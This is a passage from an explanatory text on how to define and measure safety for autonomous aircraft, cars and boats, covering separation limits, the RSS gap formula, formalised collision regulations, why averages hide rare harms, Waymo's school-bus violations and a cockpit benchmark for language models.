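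The best-known condition is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically of each other. According to *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023), a Federal Aviation Administration study group derived these limits in 1969 from the distances pilots reported in about 4,500 near misses the year before. The limits have a weaker basis than their long use suggests, because frightened pilots may misjudge distance.

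A near mid-air collision occurs only when both limits are broken at once, so the safety margin is the larger of the horizontal and vertical margins. If two aircraft pass 300 ft apart horizontally and 250 ft apart vertically, the horizontal margin is 300 − 500 = −200 ft and the vertical margin is 250 − 100 = +150 ft. The overall margin is +150 ft, so there is no near mid-air collision.

By the time a near mid-air collision happens, the aircraft have already failed to keep a proper distance. A second condition, loss of "well clear", therefore covers a much larger volume. *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay* (2025) gives the definition for cooperative aircraft (those that broadcast their position) en route. They lose well clear when they are on course to pass within 4,000 ft of each other horizontally, are about 35 seconds or less from passing, and are within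 450 ft vertically.

The time limit makes the volume grow with closing speed. Two aircraft closing at 400 knots reach the 35-second limit when nearly 4 nautical miles apart, and two closing at 100 knots reach it at about 1 nautical mile. The designers of the F-16's ground collision system had chosen a time limit over a distance limit for the same reason.

There is much less agreement about small drones and air taxis. *Wireless communication for safe UAVs* (2019) lists well-clear distances for drones from about 6 m to 600 m or more. In *AAM-Gym* (2022), Brittain, Alvarez and colleagues set their air-taxi simulator to count a near mid-air collision at 150 m and a loss of well clear at 450 m, but left both distances adjustable because there was no agreed well-clear standard for air taxis. The choice of condition greatly affected how safe their controllers looked. In the traffic it had trained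 on, the best controller had about 99% fewer near mid-air collisions than aircraft that took no avoiding action, but only 50% fewer losses of well clear.

A condition also has to suit the craft. In *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone*, Callari, Kamon and colleagues (2026) at Amazon Prime Air simulated a delivery drone that may move only 30 m off its route to avoid another aircraft, which won't reliably restore a 500 ft gap. They counted a collision when an aircraft entered a cylinder around the drone with a radius of 7 m and a height of 7 m, or, for hot-air balloons, a sphere with a radius of 17.5 m. This definition is reasonable for a last-resort system meant to prevent collisions. It shouldn't replace a limit on keeping clear, because a drone could pass 8 m from a helicopter without counting as a collision, and the pilot would not agree that it had kept clear.

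### A distance that depends on speed and brakes

A car needs a far bigger gap on a motorway than in a car park, so no single distance suits both. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a model that calculates the gap. All three worked at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems. They wanted to turn the legal duty to take reasonable care into mathematics.

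They began with the common-sense rule that a driver who hits someone from behind is responsible. It soon runs into trouble, for example if the front car slows on a hill and rolls backwards into the car behind. But as long as nobody reverses, the rear driver's duty is to leave enough room to stop. RSS assumes a bad case in which the front car suddenly brakes hard, while the rear car keeps accelerating until its driver or software responds, and then brakes only as hard as it can guarantee. The minimum gap is:

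d = v·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v + a·ρ)² / (2b) − u² / (2B)

The rear car travels at speed v and the front car at speed u. During the response time ρ, the rear car accelerates at up to a. It then brakes at b or harder, while the front car brakes at up to B. The first three terms add up to the distance the rear car covers before it stops, and the last is the front car's stopping distance. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

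Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², and braking of 4 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front. The gap must be 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 m. If worn brakes cut the rear car's guaranteed braking to 3 m/s², the gap must be about 59 m.

The result depends on these assumptions. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it despite keeping the required gap. Setting B to infinity would remove that risk, but the rear car would then have to assume that every car ahead could stop instantly. In the example, the gap would grow to 65 m, and traffic would not flow normally if everyone drove like that. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore want regulators to set the values. That seems right, since the choice is about how much risk and delay people will accept.

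A gap below the minimum isn't automatically the rear car's fault, because another driver may have just cut in. RSS requires a "proper response". *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formally checking the model, explains that a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake as it likes within its limits, but a car that is too close must carry out a set evasive manoeuvre within its response time. The survey boat could use a similar condition. If a fishing boat steers straight at it, the 150 m condition will fail whatever the survey boat does, but a second condition on how promptly the survey boat moved away would show whether it responded properly.

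*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) shows that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, because it compares only their final positions. Suppose a sports car follows a lorry, both at 20 m/s. The lorry brakes at 4 m/s², and the sports car responds after 1 second without accelerating, then brakes at 8 m/s². The formula gives a minimum gap of zero because the sports car stops in a shorter distance. But the sports car gains 2 m on the lorry during the response time and another 2 m before their speeds match, so any gap under 4 m ends in a crash. The original proof is sound because it assumes that the front car brakes harder, but an engineer who applied the formula without checking that assumption would approve a dangerous gap. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases.

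They also point out that the inputs are hard to know. Brakes fade when they overheat, a car in a bend has less grip left for braking, and the car ahead may have upgraded brakes. Using the values for an icy hill everywhere would be safe, but few people would want to ride in a car that drove that way.

### Putting the collision regulations into logic

The 1972 international collision regulations at sea (COLREGs) were written for human officers. *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships* (2022) notes that the 41 rules lack specific, measurable quantities. Terms such as "safe distance" and "shall give way" have no standard numerical definition, according to *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (2025).

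Researchers have had to supply the numbers themselves. The regulations describe three kinds of encounter between two power-driven vessels: crossing, head-on and overtaking. Usually one vessel must give way and the other must "stand on", meaning that it keeps its course and speed. Krasowski and Althoff (2024), in *Provable Traffic Rule Compliance in Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Open Sea*, wrote these duties in temporal logic. With their time settings filled in, the rule for a vessel that must give way in a crossing is roughly:

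G (lasting crossing encounter ⇒ F[0,130] (clear turn) and F[60,200] (no longer on a collision course))

The arrow means "implies". An encounter counts as lasting if it will persist for 60 seconds, the time a human operator would need to decide that it is real. The vessel must then make a clear turn to the right within 130 seconds, meaning a turn of at least 20° so that the other crew can see it. It must also be off the collision course at some point between 60 and 200 seconds, and the check for a collision course covers the next 420 seconds. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) uses one template of this kind for all three give-way duties and changes the type of encounter for each.

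The formula is precise, but the numbers are the researchers' own interpretation. Krasowski and Althoff set their head-on angle at 5°, while *Staying on Spec* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) uses 10° on either side of the bow. The settings also suit a particular ship, a simulated container vessel 175 m long on the open sea. A fishing boat at 8 knots covers almost 250 m in 60 seconds, so with these settings the survey boat could still be deciding whether the encounter was real when the fishing boat reached it. The harbour authority could reuse the structure of the rule but would need much shorter times.

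### When a duty resists formulas

The work on the collision regulations suggests that some written duties can be turned into formal specifications that tools can check, although Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, considered this impossible at the time. But if the other vessel fails to give way, an autonomous ship must take last-minute action to minimise the risk of collision. The regulations don't define "minimise risk", so Krasowski and Althoff could not formally specify or verify it, and they specified manoeuvres instead. The ship normally steers behind the other vessel's stern, turns 90° if the other vessel is nearly dead ahead, and speeds up if the other vessel is approaching from astern and a short burst of speed is certain to resolve the danger. A tester can check that the ship carried out the specified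 manoeuvre, but not that it was the least risky one available.

Another option is to have qualified people judge the run. Carvell, Thomas and colleagues did this in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) with two AI agents that direct simulated aircraft. Their project involves NATS, which provides air traffic control in the UK, the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute. New controllers at NATS take a five-month basic course that follows the UK regulator's requirements, and the researchers adapted the course's practical assessment for machines. They dropped radio communication and human factors, such as resilience after a mistake, and kept safety, controlling, planning and coordination with neighbouring sectors.

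Each agent handled three 30-minute exercises that its developers hadn't seen. An instructor watched each run, graded every competency on a four-point scale from "not achieved" to "fully achieved", and wrote a report explaining the grades. A certified assessor then read all the reports and gave an overall grade for each competency. To pass, a candidate must be satisfactory in every competency.

Neither agent learned its behaviour from data. Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with experts, and Falcon searches for efficient flight paths with an optimisation algorithm. In the first round, in January 2025, both failed. The developers then revised Hawk, and the assessors tested it again in August:

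| Agent and test date | Safety | Controlling | Planning | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Hawk, August 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Falcon, January 2025 | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

On this course, aircraft must be at least 5 nautical miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically. Falcon never broke that limit, so it would have passed a test with only that numerical condition. The assessor gave it a failing safety grade because in several situations it had not *ensured* separation. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft apart even if they give no further instructions. If two aircraft are converging at the same level, a controller might plan to turn one of them in three minutes. The aircraft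 are far enough apart now, but they will stay so only if the radio works and the pilot responds promptly. The assessor's comments on Hawk describe one unsafe clearance and six failures to ensure separation, again without any loss of separation.

Small, isolated mistakes rarely fail a candidate, but assessors often lower the grade severely for a single perceived safety error. Averaging the grades across exercises would make that error look minor.

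Instructors also disagree with each other. The researchers had at least seven instructors independently grade each of 19 runs, some by human trainees and some by agents. On two measures of agreement, where 1 means identical rankings, the instructors scored 0.59 and 0.64. They were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading trainees. Carvell and colleagues call the agreement strong, but "moderate" seems fairer. It is good enough to tell a competent controller from a poor one, but one instructor's view shouldn't decide the result of a borderline run.

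Local skippers could judge in the same way whether the survey boat meets its duty not to obstruct other craft, by grading replays of its runs mixed with replays of runs by human operators. Some of what the skippers notice may later be written as a formula. "Ensured", for instance, could mean that at every moment of the run, the boat would stay at least 150 m from crewed craft for the next minute even if it received no new commands.

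### How conditions go wrong

Every condition measures a proxy for harm, and the proxy can be wrong. Porres and colleagues reviewed 132 papers on ship navigation algorithms and found that 82% defined safety by the distance or time to the closest point of approach, while only 48% complied with the collision regulations. An algorithm can keep a good distance in simulation by turning left where human skippers expect it to turn right, and the measured distance won't show the problem until a real skipper reacts. The reserve boundary is also an imperfect proxy. The survey boat could stay 20 m outside it and still smother seagrass with sediment stirred up by its propeller, or cross the reserve at high tide without touching the seagrass. The operator should therefore occasionally send a diver to check the seagrass against the log.

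Sometimes a system breaks a limit for a good reason. Fisher and colleagues contrast a car that speeds because it has the wrong speed limit with one that speeds because that seems the only way to avoid an accident. They add that German law at the time did not allow speeding even in a life-threatening situation, so a good reason may not be a legal one. Both cars would fail the same condition. It's better to keep the condition strict, because the test couldn't detect a violation if the condition included "unless necessary". The test should record the violation, and the system should log what it had detected and which options it had rejected. If the survey boat cuts through the reserve to avoid a fishing boat, it fails the reserve condition, and the log should show that it followed its ranking.

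Conditions can also contradict each other. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a vessel that another is overtaking while a third crosses its path. It must keep its course for the overtaking vessel and turn right for the crossing one. The regulations put avoiding a collision above strict compliance with the encounter rules, but don't specify which of those rules to follow when they conflict. Krasowski and Althoff left this problem out by considering only two vessels.

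RSS mostly avoids conflicts between duties in its single-lane case because every duty there limits how fast a car may accelerate. A car can work out the limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that this method would fail if the front car also had to speed up for someone approaching from behind. The survey boat has the same problem, because it must stop its propeller when a swimmer is 25 m away, even though it may need the propeller to get away from a fishing boat.

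Lercher and colleagues rank the duties only where the law does, then check whether the vessel had a choice in each violation. In seven simulated encounters with up to four vessels, they showed that every violation was either forced by a duty of higher or incomparable priority, or unavoidable with the manoeuvres available. For a tester, this check is much more useful than a count of broken rules.

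The last problem is knowing where the other craft really were. If the tester calculates distances from the survey boat's own radar and cameras, a kayak that the boat never detected will be missing from the log, so the worst failure will look like a perfect run. The other craft therefore need their own position loggers. Even a sensor that detects everything has characteristic errors. Callari and colleagues explain that cameras measure an aircraft's direction well but its distance poorly, and that the reverse is true of Doppler radar. Krasowski and Althoff assume that their ship observes the other vessel without error. *Plan-and-Avoid* (2026), a study of aircraft coordination, acknowledges that its well-clear definition assumes exact positions and needs extending to allow for uncertainty.

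Dietrich and colleagues deal with this by calculating the margin as an interval, from the lowest to the highest value that the other vessel's possible positions allow. Suppose the log shows a closest pass of 158 m, and each of the two positions could be wrong by 5 m. The true distance is between 148 m and 168 m, so the margin is between −2 m and +18 m, and nobody can tell whether the boat broke the rule. The tester should record that run as undecided. With these loggers, only a measured distance of at least 160 m is a clear pass.

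## Why averages are a poor measure of safety

After 10,000 test runs, a tester has 10,000 safety margins and a list of violations, and the harbour authority wants to know whether the survey boat is safe. The easiest answer is an average. In *Risk-averse autonomous systems*, Wang and Chapman (2021) call this way of summarising outcomes "risk-neutral" and say its key limitation is that it ignores everything about the outcomes except their mean. That hardly matters for fuel use, because a trip that uses less fuel makes up for one that uses more, but a wide pass on one run doesn't make up for a collision on another.

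### Good runs cancel bad ones

Suppose one boat passes a fishing boat at 500 m in 99 runs and hits it in the hundredth. Its average passing distance is (99 × 500 + 0) / 100 = 495 m. A second boat passes at 300 m every time, so its average is 300 m. Judged by the average, the boat that collided is much safer. The extra distance in its other 99 runs added almost nothing to safety, but it outweighs the collision in the average.

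Scores for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with software tools, can have the same defect. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) survey the measures in use, including the Tool Dexterity Index that AlShikh and colleagues proposed in 2025. An agent gets +1 for using a tool well, −1 for misusing it and −0.5 for ignoring a better one, and the index is the total divided by the number of opportunities. An agent with 98 good uses and 2 misuses scores 0.96, while an agent with 97 good uses that ignores a better tool 3 times scores 0.955. The first agent scores higher, even though it would be the more dangerous one if the tool were a boat's throttle and a swimmer were nearby.

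Lassiter and Bent also give the usual score for navigation, which weights each successful run by the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken. If the survey boat travels 1,250 m instead of 1,000 m to stay away from a swimmer, it scores 0.8. If it takes the shortest path and passes close to the swimmer, it scores 1, unless the tester has defined success to exclude passing that close.

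### Rare conditions disappear into common ones

Suppose the survey boat has no violations in 9,900 daytime runs and 20 violations in 100 night runs near small craft. Its overall violation rate is 0.2%, but its rate at night near small craft is 20%. The safe daytime runs lower the average without reducing the risk to a skipper who meets the boat at night.

The overall rate also depends on how often the boat works in each condition:

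overall rate = (share of day runs × day rate) + (share of night runs × night rate)

Night work near small craft makes up 1% of the tests, so the overall rate is 0.99 × 0% + 0.01 × 20% = 0.2%. If the operator then wins a contract that raises this work to 30% of service, the overall rate becomes 0.70 × 0% + 0.30 × 20% = 6%, which is 30 times higher even though the software has not changed.

An average can make an improvement look like a decline. If the developer halves the night rate to 10% just as the night contract starts, the overall rate still rises from 0.2% to 3%, and anyone watching only the overall rate would conclude that the update had made the boat less safe.

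Averages also hide differences in the human record that people compare machines with. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, point out that deaths per mile in Pennsylvania are about five times higher on the most dangerous type of road than on the safest, the Pennsylvania Turnpike. A mediocre driving system that stayed on the Turnpike could easily have a lower death rate than the state average.

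### A few events carry most of the harm

An average converges after few runs when every run contributes a similar amount, but runs rarely cause similar amounts of harm. Suppose each trip has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision costing $5 million, and otherwise costs $20 in scratched paint. The true average is about $520 a trip. In a trial of 1,000 trips, there is about a 90% chance of no collision, and the measured average is then $20. With one collision, it is about $5,020. No trial of this length can produce an average close to $520, and two operators with identical boats could honestly publish figures that differ by a factor of 250.

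Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, argues that when losses have a long tail, the mean doesn't summarise the tail, which is what needs measuring. Navaie is concerned with research on advanced AI, where the worst losses could be irreversible, but the same arithmetic applies to boats. Navaie considers a 99.9% test score less informative than the 0.1% of cases that failed, because a safety claim has to rule those cases out.

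Fleets of identical machines have a longer tail of rare, severe outcomes because many machines can fail at once, whereas human drivers mostly make mistakes one at a time. Koopman and Widen warn that when every car has the same computer driver, a bad software update or an unusual event could cause many severe crashes at once, making any forecast that treats failures as independent unreliable. One of their examples is a power cut that puts out the traffic lights. *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026) reports that robotaxis from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, froze and blocked other cars during a major power failure in San Francisco in December 2025. Averages from an uneventful year would not have revealed this risk.

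### Risk can move from one group to another

An average combines everyone's risk, so it can fall while one group's risk rises. Suppose the survey boat, which has no crew, replaces a crewed launch. The launch injured four of its crew and no swimmers over ten years, and the survey boat injures two swimmers over the same length of time. Total injuries have halved, but they now fall on swimmers, who had no part in the survey, instead of surveyors, who were paid and knew the risks.

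Koopman and Widen call this risk transfer. In one of their examples, road deaths halve while pedestrian deaths double. In another, total deaths fall by 50%, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. A 2020 ethics report for the European Commission recommended that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm to road users falls.

That rule is hard to apply because, with enough groups and few accidents, at least one group will probably look worse off by chance. Koopman and Widen list many groups that might deserve separate attention, including road workers, children, cyclists, people with mobility restrictions and people with darker skin. The verifier should therefore name the groups before testing, as with any other condition. In the harbour, the obvious groups are swimmers and small-boat crews.

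A designer can also transfer risk on purpose. If a crash is unavoidable, the software might steer towards the people who would suffer the least harm in total. Koopman and Widen suggest that, for now, once harm to someone is reasonably likely, the vehicle may try to reduce it but may not endanger anyone who was not already in danger. The car may not swerve away from a tree into a pedestrian, even to save several passengers. They admit that this rule probably doesn't minimise total harm.

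This rule could work quite badly on the water. If the survey boat can avoid a swimmer only by cutting across a fishing boat's bow, the rule forbids the turn, even though the propeller would probably kill the swimmer and a collision with the fishing boat might only bruise its crew. A better rule would let the survey boat impose a small risk to avoid a near-certain death, but someone would have to decide how small the risk must be.

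### Risk ratios and induced collisions

Aviation engineers judge a collision avoidance system by its risk ratio. They simulate a large set of encounters between aircraft twice, with the system and without it, and count the near mid-air collisions:

risk ratio = near mid-air collisions with the system / near mid-air collisions without it

A ratio of 1 means the system made no difference overall, and a ratio of 0 means it prevented every event. Brittain and colleagues' best air-taxi controller achieved a 99% reduction, which is a ratio of about 0.01.

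The collisions that remain come from two sources. Some would have happened anyway and the system failed to prevent them, so engineers call them unresolved. Others are induced, which means that the aircraft would have passed safely if the system had done nothing. For example, two aircraft are about to pass 600 ft apart vertically, a faulty altimeter puts them at the same height, and the system tells one of them to climb into the other. The ratio can therefore be written as:

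risk ratio = (unresolved + induced) / near mid-air collisions without the system

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 encounters end in a near mid-air collision without the system. With it, 10 of those 100 still do, and so do 8 encounters that would otherwise have been harmless. The risk ratio is (10 + 8) / 100 = 0.18, an 82% reduction. A system that left 18 near mid-air collisions unresolved and induced none would have the same ratio. But the 8 induced ones endanger crews who would have been safe without the system, which is another case of risk transfer. They also indicate a fault that engineers may be able to fix.

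Engineers should therefore report the induced part separately, here 8 / 100 = 0.08. They also need to test the survey boat in plenty of encounters where no avoiding action is needed. If every simulated encounter is a collision course, no collision can count as induced, because all of them would have happened anyway. A system that manoeuvres dangerously whenever a boat passes at a safe distance would then get a perfect score on induced collisions.

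### Waymo's injury rates and the school buses

Waymo's cars are the best-documented case of a system with a good average safety record that still failed repeatedly in a specific way. By the end of June 2026, they had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. Crashes that caused a serious injury or death were 95% below the human benchmark, with about 3 instead of the 58 or so expected from human drivers. Crashes that injured pedestrians were down 93%.

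Those are Waymo's own figures, but the company counts crashes regardless of who was at fault, adjusts the human benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive, and publishes the identifiers of the crash reports so that others can check the results. An independent study by IIHS, a US road-safety institute, reached a similar conclusion. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Counting only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, it found 68% fewer crashes and 81% fewer injury crashes than for human drivers.

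Waymo's average crash rate hides differences between cities and types of crash. In the IIHS study, its crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin sample was small, and Waymo's later figures show 84% fewer injury crashes there over 21 million miles, so the city was probably not an exception. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

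A comparison with the average human-driven car also can't show how much of the benefit comes from the AI and how much from features such as automatic emergency braking. Koopman and Widen describe a "risk subsidy", in which a car gains automatic emergency braking and a computer driver at the same time. The braking prevents many crashes and the computer driver causes some, but the car still crashes less often than an older fleet without such braking. They cite Goodall's analysis of a driver-assistance feature, which estimated that the crash rate was 11% higher with the feature on than off, even though the cars did much better than the national fleet. Nobody has shown that Waymo's computer driver adds crashes in this way, and automatic braking alone probably wouldn't produce a 95% reduction.

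US drivers must stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing. NHTSA opened a federal investigation of about 2,000 Waymo cars on 17 October 2025 (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By mid-January 2026, the Austin school district had counted 24 violations by Waymo cars (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025 (Blad, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*, 2026).

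Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on 10 December 2025 because they could drive past a stopped school bus. Its filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), traces the fault to a software release dated 20 August. The cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and some cars that had stopped correctly for a school bus then classified themselves as blocking it and drove on. Waymo knew of 12 citations from this fault and no collisions. It had installed a fix on every affected car by 17 November. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company believed its cars now did better than human drivers in this situation.

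The violations continued. The district reported five to Waymo after the company's letter of 5 November about the update, although some of those cars may not have had the update yet. Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, when every car had the update.

The January violation had a different cause. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car was the first vehicle to stop. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. The violation was the same as before, but the software fix could not have prevented it. Five other vehicles also passed that bus.

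In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the fix worked. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after the fix was supposedly complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. The public filing doesn't give the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), so the January counts from the two school districts remain the latest detailed ones. The inquiry is not a finding of fault, and the NTSB's investigation was still open when the agency published its preliminary account in March.

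Waymo's injury rates, even if accurate, reflect none of this, because no car hit a child at a bus. An average over bus encounters would not have looked alarming either. Waymo's safety chief said its cars handle thousands of school bus encounters a week. Even at only 2,000 a week, there would have been about 40,000 encounters over 20 weeks, and the 33 violations in Austin and Atlanta would be less than 0.1% of them.

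Human drivers do badly here too. Fox 7 Austin reports that the school district issued more than 7,000 violations to all vehicles over the same school year. The district's police force said that about 98% of drivers who received one did not receive a second. Comparing Waymo with these drivers is a little unfair, since one careful driver who met as many buses as a whole fleet would probably get more than one ticket too. But an average does not show whether violations continue after an attempt to correct them. A person who gets a ticket usually changes, whereas Waymo's cars still passed buses after the company had found the pattern, changed the software and told the district.

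Koopman has similarly complained that the aggregate figures on safety dashboards can work as publicity that plays down unusual cases and minor incidents, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026).

### Measures that keep failures visible

The remedy for the survey boat's night problem is to count violations separately for each region of the envelope, meaning each set of similar conditions:

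violation rate in a region = violations in the region / runs in the region

The tester then reports every rate, worst first: 20% at night near small craft and 0% by day. Neither rate changes when the mix of work changes. But each region contains fewer runs, and five clean runs are only weak evidence of safety. The rates also depend on how the tester draws the regions. If the tester had grouped dusk, night and dawn together, with 900 clean runs at dusk and dawn, the 20% would have become 2%.

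Another option is to report the worst safety margin observed in any run. Good runs can't cancel out a bad one. But the worst margin can never improve as testing continues, so a boat with 10 runs will usually look safer than the same boat with 10,000. One faulty position log can also make the measure useless. A stricter version uses the worst margin that could ever occur. Wang and Chapman think worst-case analysis suits systems whose disturbances engineers can bound with confidence, and where the resulting controller isn't too cautious to use. It doesn't suit a harbour, where a skipper could always ram the survey boat on purpose.

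Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, lies between the mean and the worst case. It is the average cost in the worst share of the runs, say the worst 5%. With the costs in order from the largest, c₁, c₂ and so on, and k the number of runs in the worst share:

CVaR = (c₁ + c₂ + … + cₖ) / k

CVaR is therefore still an average, and it can go wrong in the same way. Take the boat with 99 passes at 500 m and one collision. With a limit of 150 m, its margins are +350 m in the safe runs and −150 m in the collision. The average of its five worst margins is (−150 + 4 × 350) / 5 = +250 m. The boat that always passes at 300 m gets +150 m, so the boat that collided still scores better. The tester can prevent this by averaging the depth of the violation instead of the margin, with every safe run counted as zero. The five worst runs then average 150 / 5 = 30 m for the boat that collided and 0 m for the other.

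Safety-gated success combines safety with getting the job done. A run succeeds only if the craft reaches every goal and breaks no safety limit at any point:

safety-gated success = runs with every goal reached and no violation / all runs

If both boats finish their surveys in every run, the measures compare as follows:

| Measure | 99 passes at 500 m, one collision | 100 passes at 300 m |
|---|---|---|
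| Average distance | 495 m | 300 m |
| Violation rate | 1% | 0% |
| Worst margin | −150 m | +150 m |
| CVaR of margins, worst 5% | +250 m | +150 m |
| CVaR of violation depth, worst 5% | 30 m | 0 m |
| Safety-gated success | 99% | 100% |

All but two of the measures lead to the right choice of boat, but they don't all convey what happened. For example, "99% success" leaves out the collision with a fishing boat.

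Yuan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *AeroCopilotBench*, used safety-gated success to test how well language models handle emergencies in a simulated cockpit. The model plays the pilot who watches the instruments and works the switches while someone else flies. There are 73 tasks, such as restarting a failed engine, for two types of light aircraft, and 259 safety limits taken from the aircraft's handbooks. If a model breaks a limit, the run fails even if the model later puts things right, and the simulator gives no warning. Twelve models tried each task three times. The three with the highest success rates were:

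| Model | Average goals reached | Runs with no violation | Safety-gated success | Tasks passed all three times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5% | 97.3% | 72.6% | 53.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84.9% | 99.5% | 59.4% | 42.5% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 82.8% | 90.4% | 58.9% | 50.7% |

A report could thus give the best model's score as 93.5%, 72.6% or 53.4% from the same set of runs. A pilot would care most about the last figure, the share of tasks passed on all three attempts, because a pilot can't rely on an assistant that restarts the engine on only two attempts out of three. If every task had been equally hard for GPT-5.6 Sol, a 72.6% success rate would have led to three passes out of three on only 38% of tasks. The actual figure was 53.4%, so the failures were concentrated in particular tasks, which is useful to anyone trying to fix them.

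The gated score counts a forgotten switch and a dangerous action as the same failure, so anyone judging safety also needs the violation count. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7 Max have almost the same success rate, but Gemini broke a safety limit in 1 of its 219 runs and Qwen in 21. Across all 12 models, 1,604 of the 2,628 runs failed, and only 20 of those had completed the task and failed purely because of a safety violation. Most of the other failed runs had left some step undone. The models also had to work from memory, without the handbook and checklist that a real cockpit would have.

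### The case for averages

A defender of averages can point out that every alternative here is also a rate or comes from a finite number of runs. "No violations at night" means none in the night runs the tester carried out. If safety could never be expressed as a rate, no craft would pass, including those with human skippers. Koopman and Widen themselves describe a rate, though without giving a number, when they ask for "vanishingly small amounts" of negligent driving.

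Single incidents can mislead as badly as averages. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and that, according to the company's own model, an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. If that is right, the car did better than an attentive human would have, but only a comparison with other drivers can show this.

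The most serious argument for judging by averages is that refusing a system that is safer on average can lead to more deaths. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year somewhere and machines would kill 900, each year of delay means up to 100 more deaths. Koopman and Widen attribute the popular version of this argument to a 2017 report by Kalra and Groves, which they read as calling for deployment once the cars are 10% better than human drivers. If the benchmark behind Waymo's figures is sound, keeping its cars off the road until they could handle every school bus would have meant about 55 more crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

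Koopman and Widen accept that a machine should be at least as safe overall as the human drivers it replaces, but they argue that this is not enough. One reason is that nobody can know the net effect on deaths early on. US drivers cover about 74 million miles per death, and when Koopman and Widen wrote, robotaxi companies claimed to have driven perhaps one to three million miles each. An early promise of lives saved is therefore a forecast, and the people who bear the risk in the meantime may not be the ones who benefit later.

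They also argue that the law doesn't offset deaths against lives saved. Someone who has saved 1,000 lives is still guilty of killing one person through negligence, and they see no reason to treat a computer driver differently. When crashes follow a pattern that the maker could remove at reasonable cost, they expect the public to be angry about the victims even if the overall safety record is good. That anger could set the technology back and lead to more deaths.

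The argument about forecasts has weakened since 2024, because Waymo's advantage on injuries has now been observed over 271 million miles. At the average human rate, though, that distance would produce only three or four deaths, too few to settle much about fatalities. The argument about fixable patterns has held up better. A company can usually correct a known fault while the rest of its service continues, so the choice was rarely between the present system and no system. Koopman and Widen concede that avoiding risk transfer may limit the technology's safety benefit, but they don't say how much benefit people should give up for it. If a fault were very expensive to fix and the system saved many lives regardless, the system would fail their criteria even though a plain count of lives would favor it, and measurement can't settle which standard is right.

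Few cases are that stark, because a verifier who has separate rates can restrict a system instead of rejecting it. The harbour authority can let the survey boat work by day and keep it in at night until the 20% rate comes down. Austin's school district proposed a similar restriction in November 2025, when it asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until the company could guarantee that its cars would obey the law around school buses. School Transportation News reports that Waymo "disagreed".

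## Defining the operating envelope and what tests must cover

Testers need a boat's whole operating envelope in writing before they can judge how much of it they have covered. One limit might be a harbour authority's ban on a survey boat working at night. Somebody then has to decide whether night begins at sunset, at the end of twilight or at a set light-meter reading, because these give different times and the boat's software needs one of them.

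### Writing the envelope down

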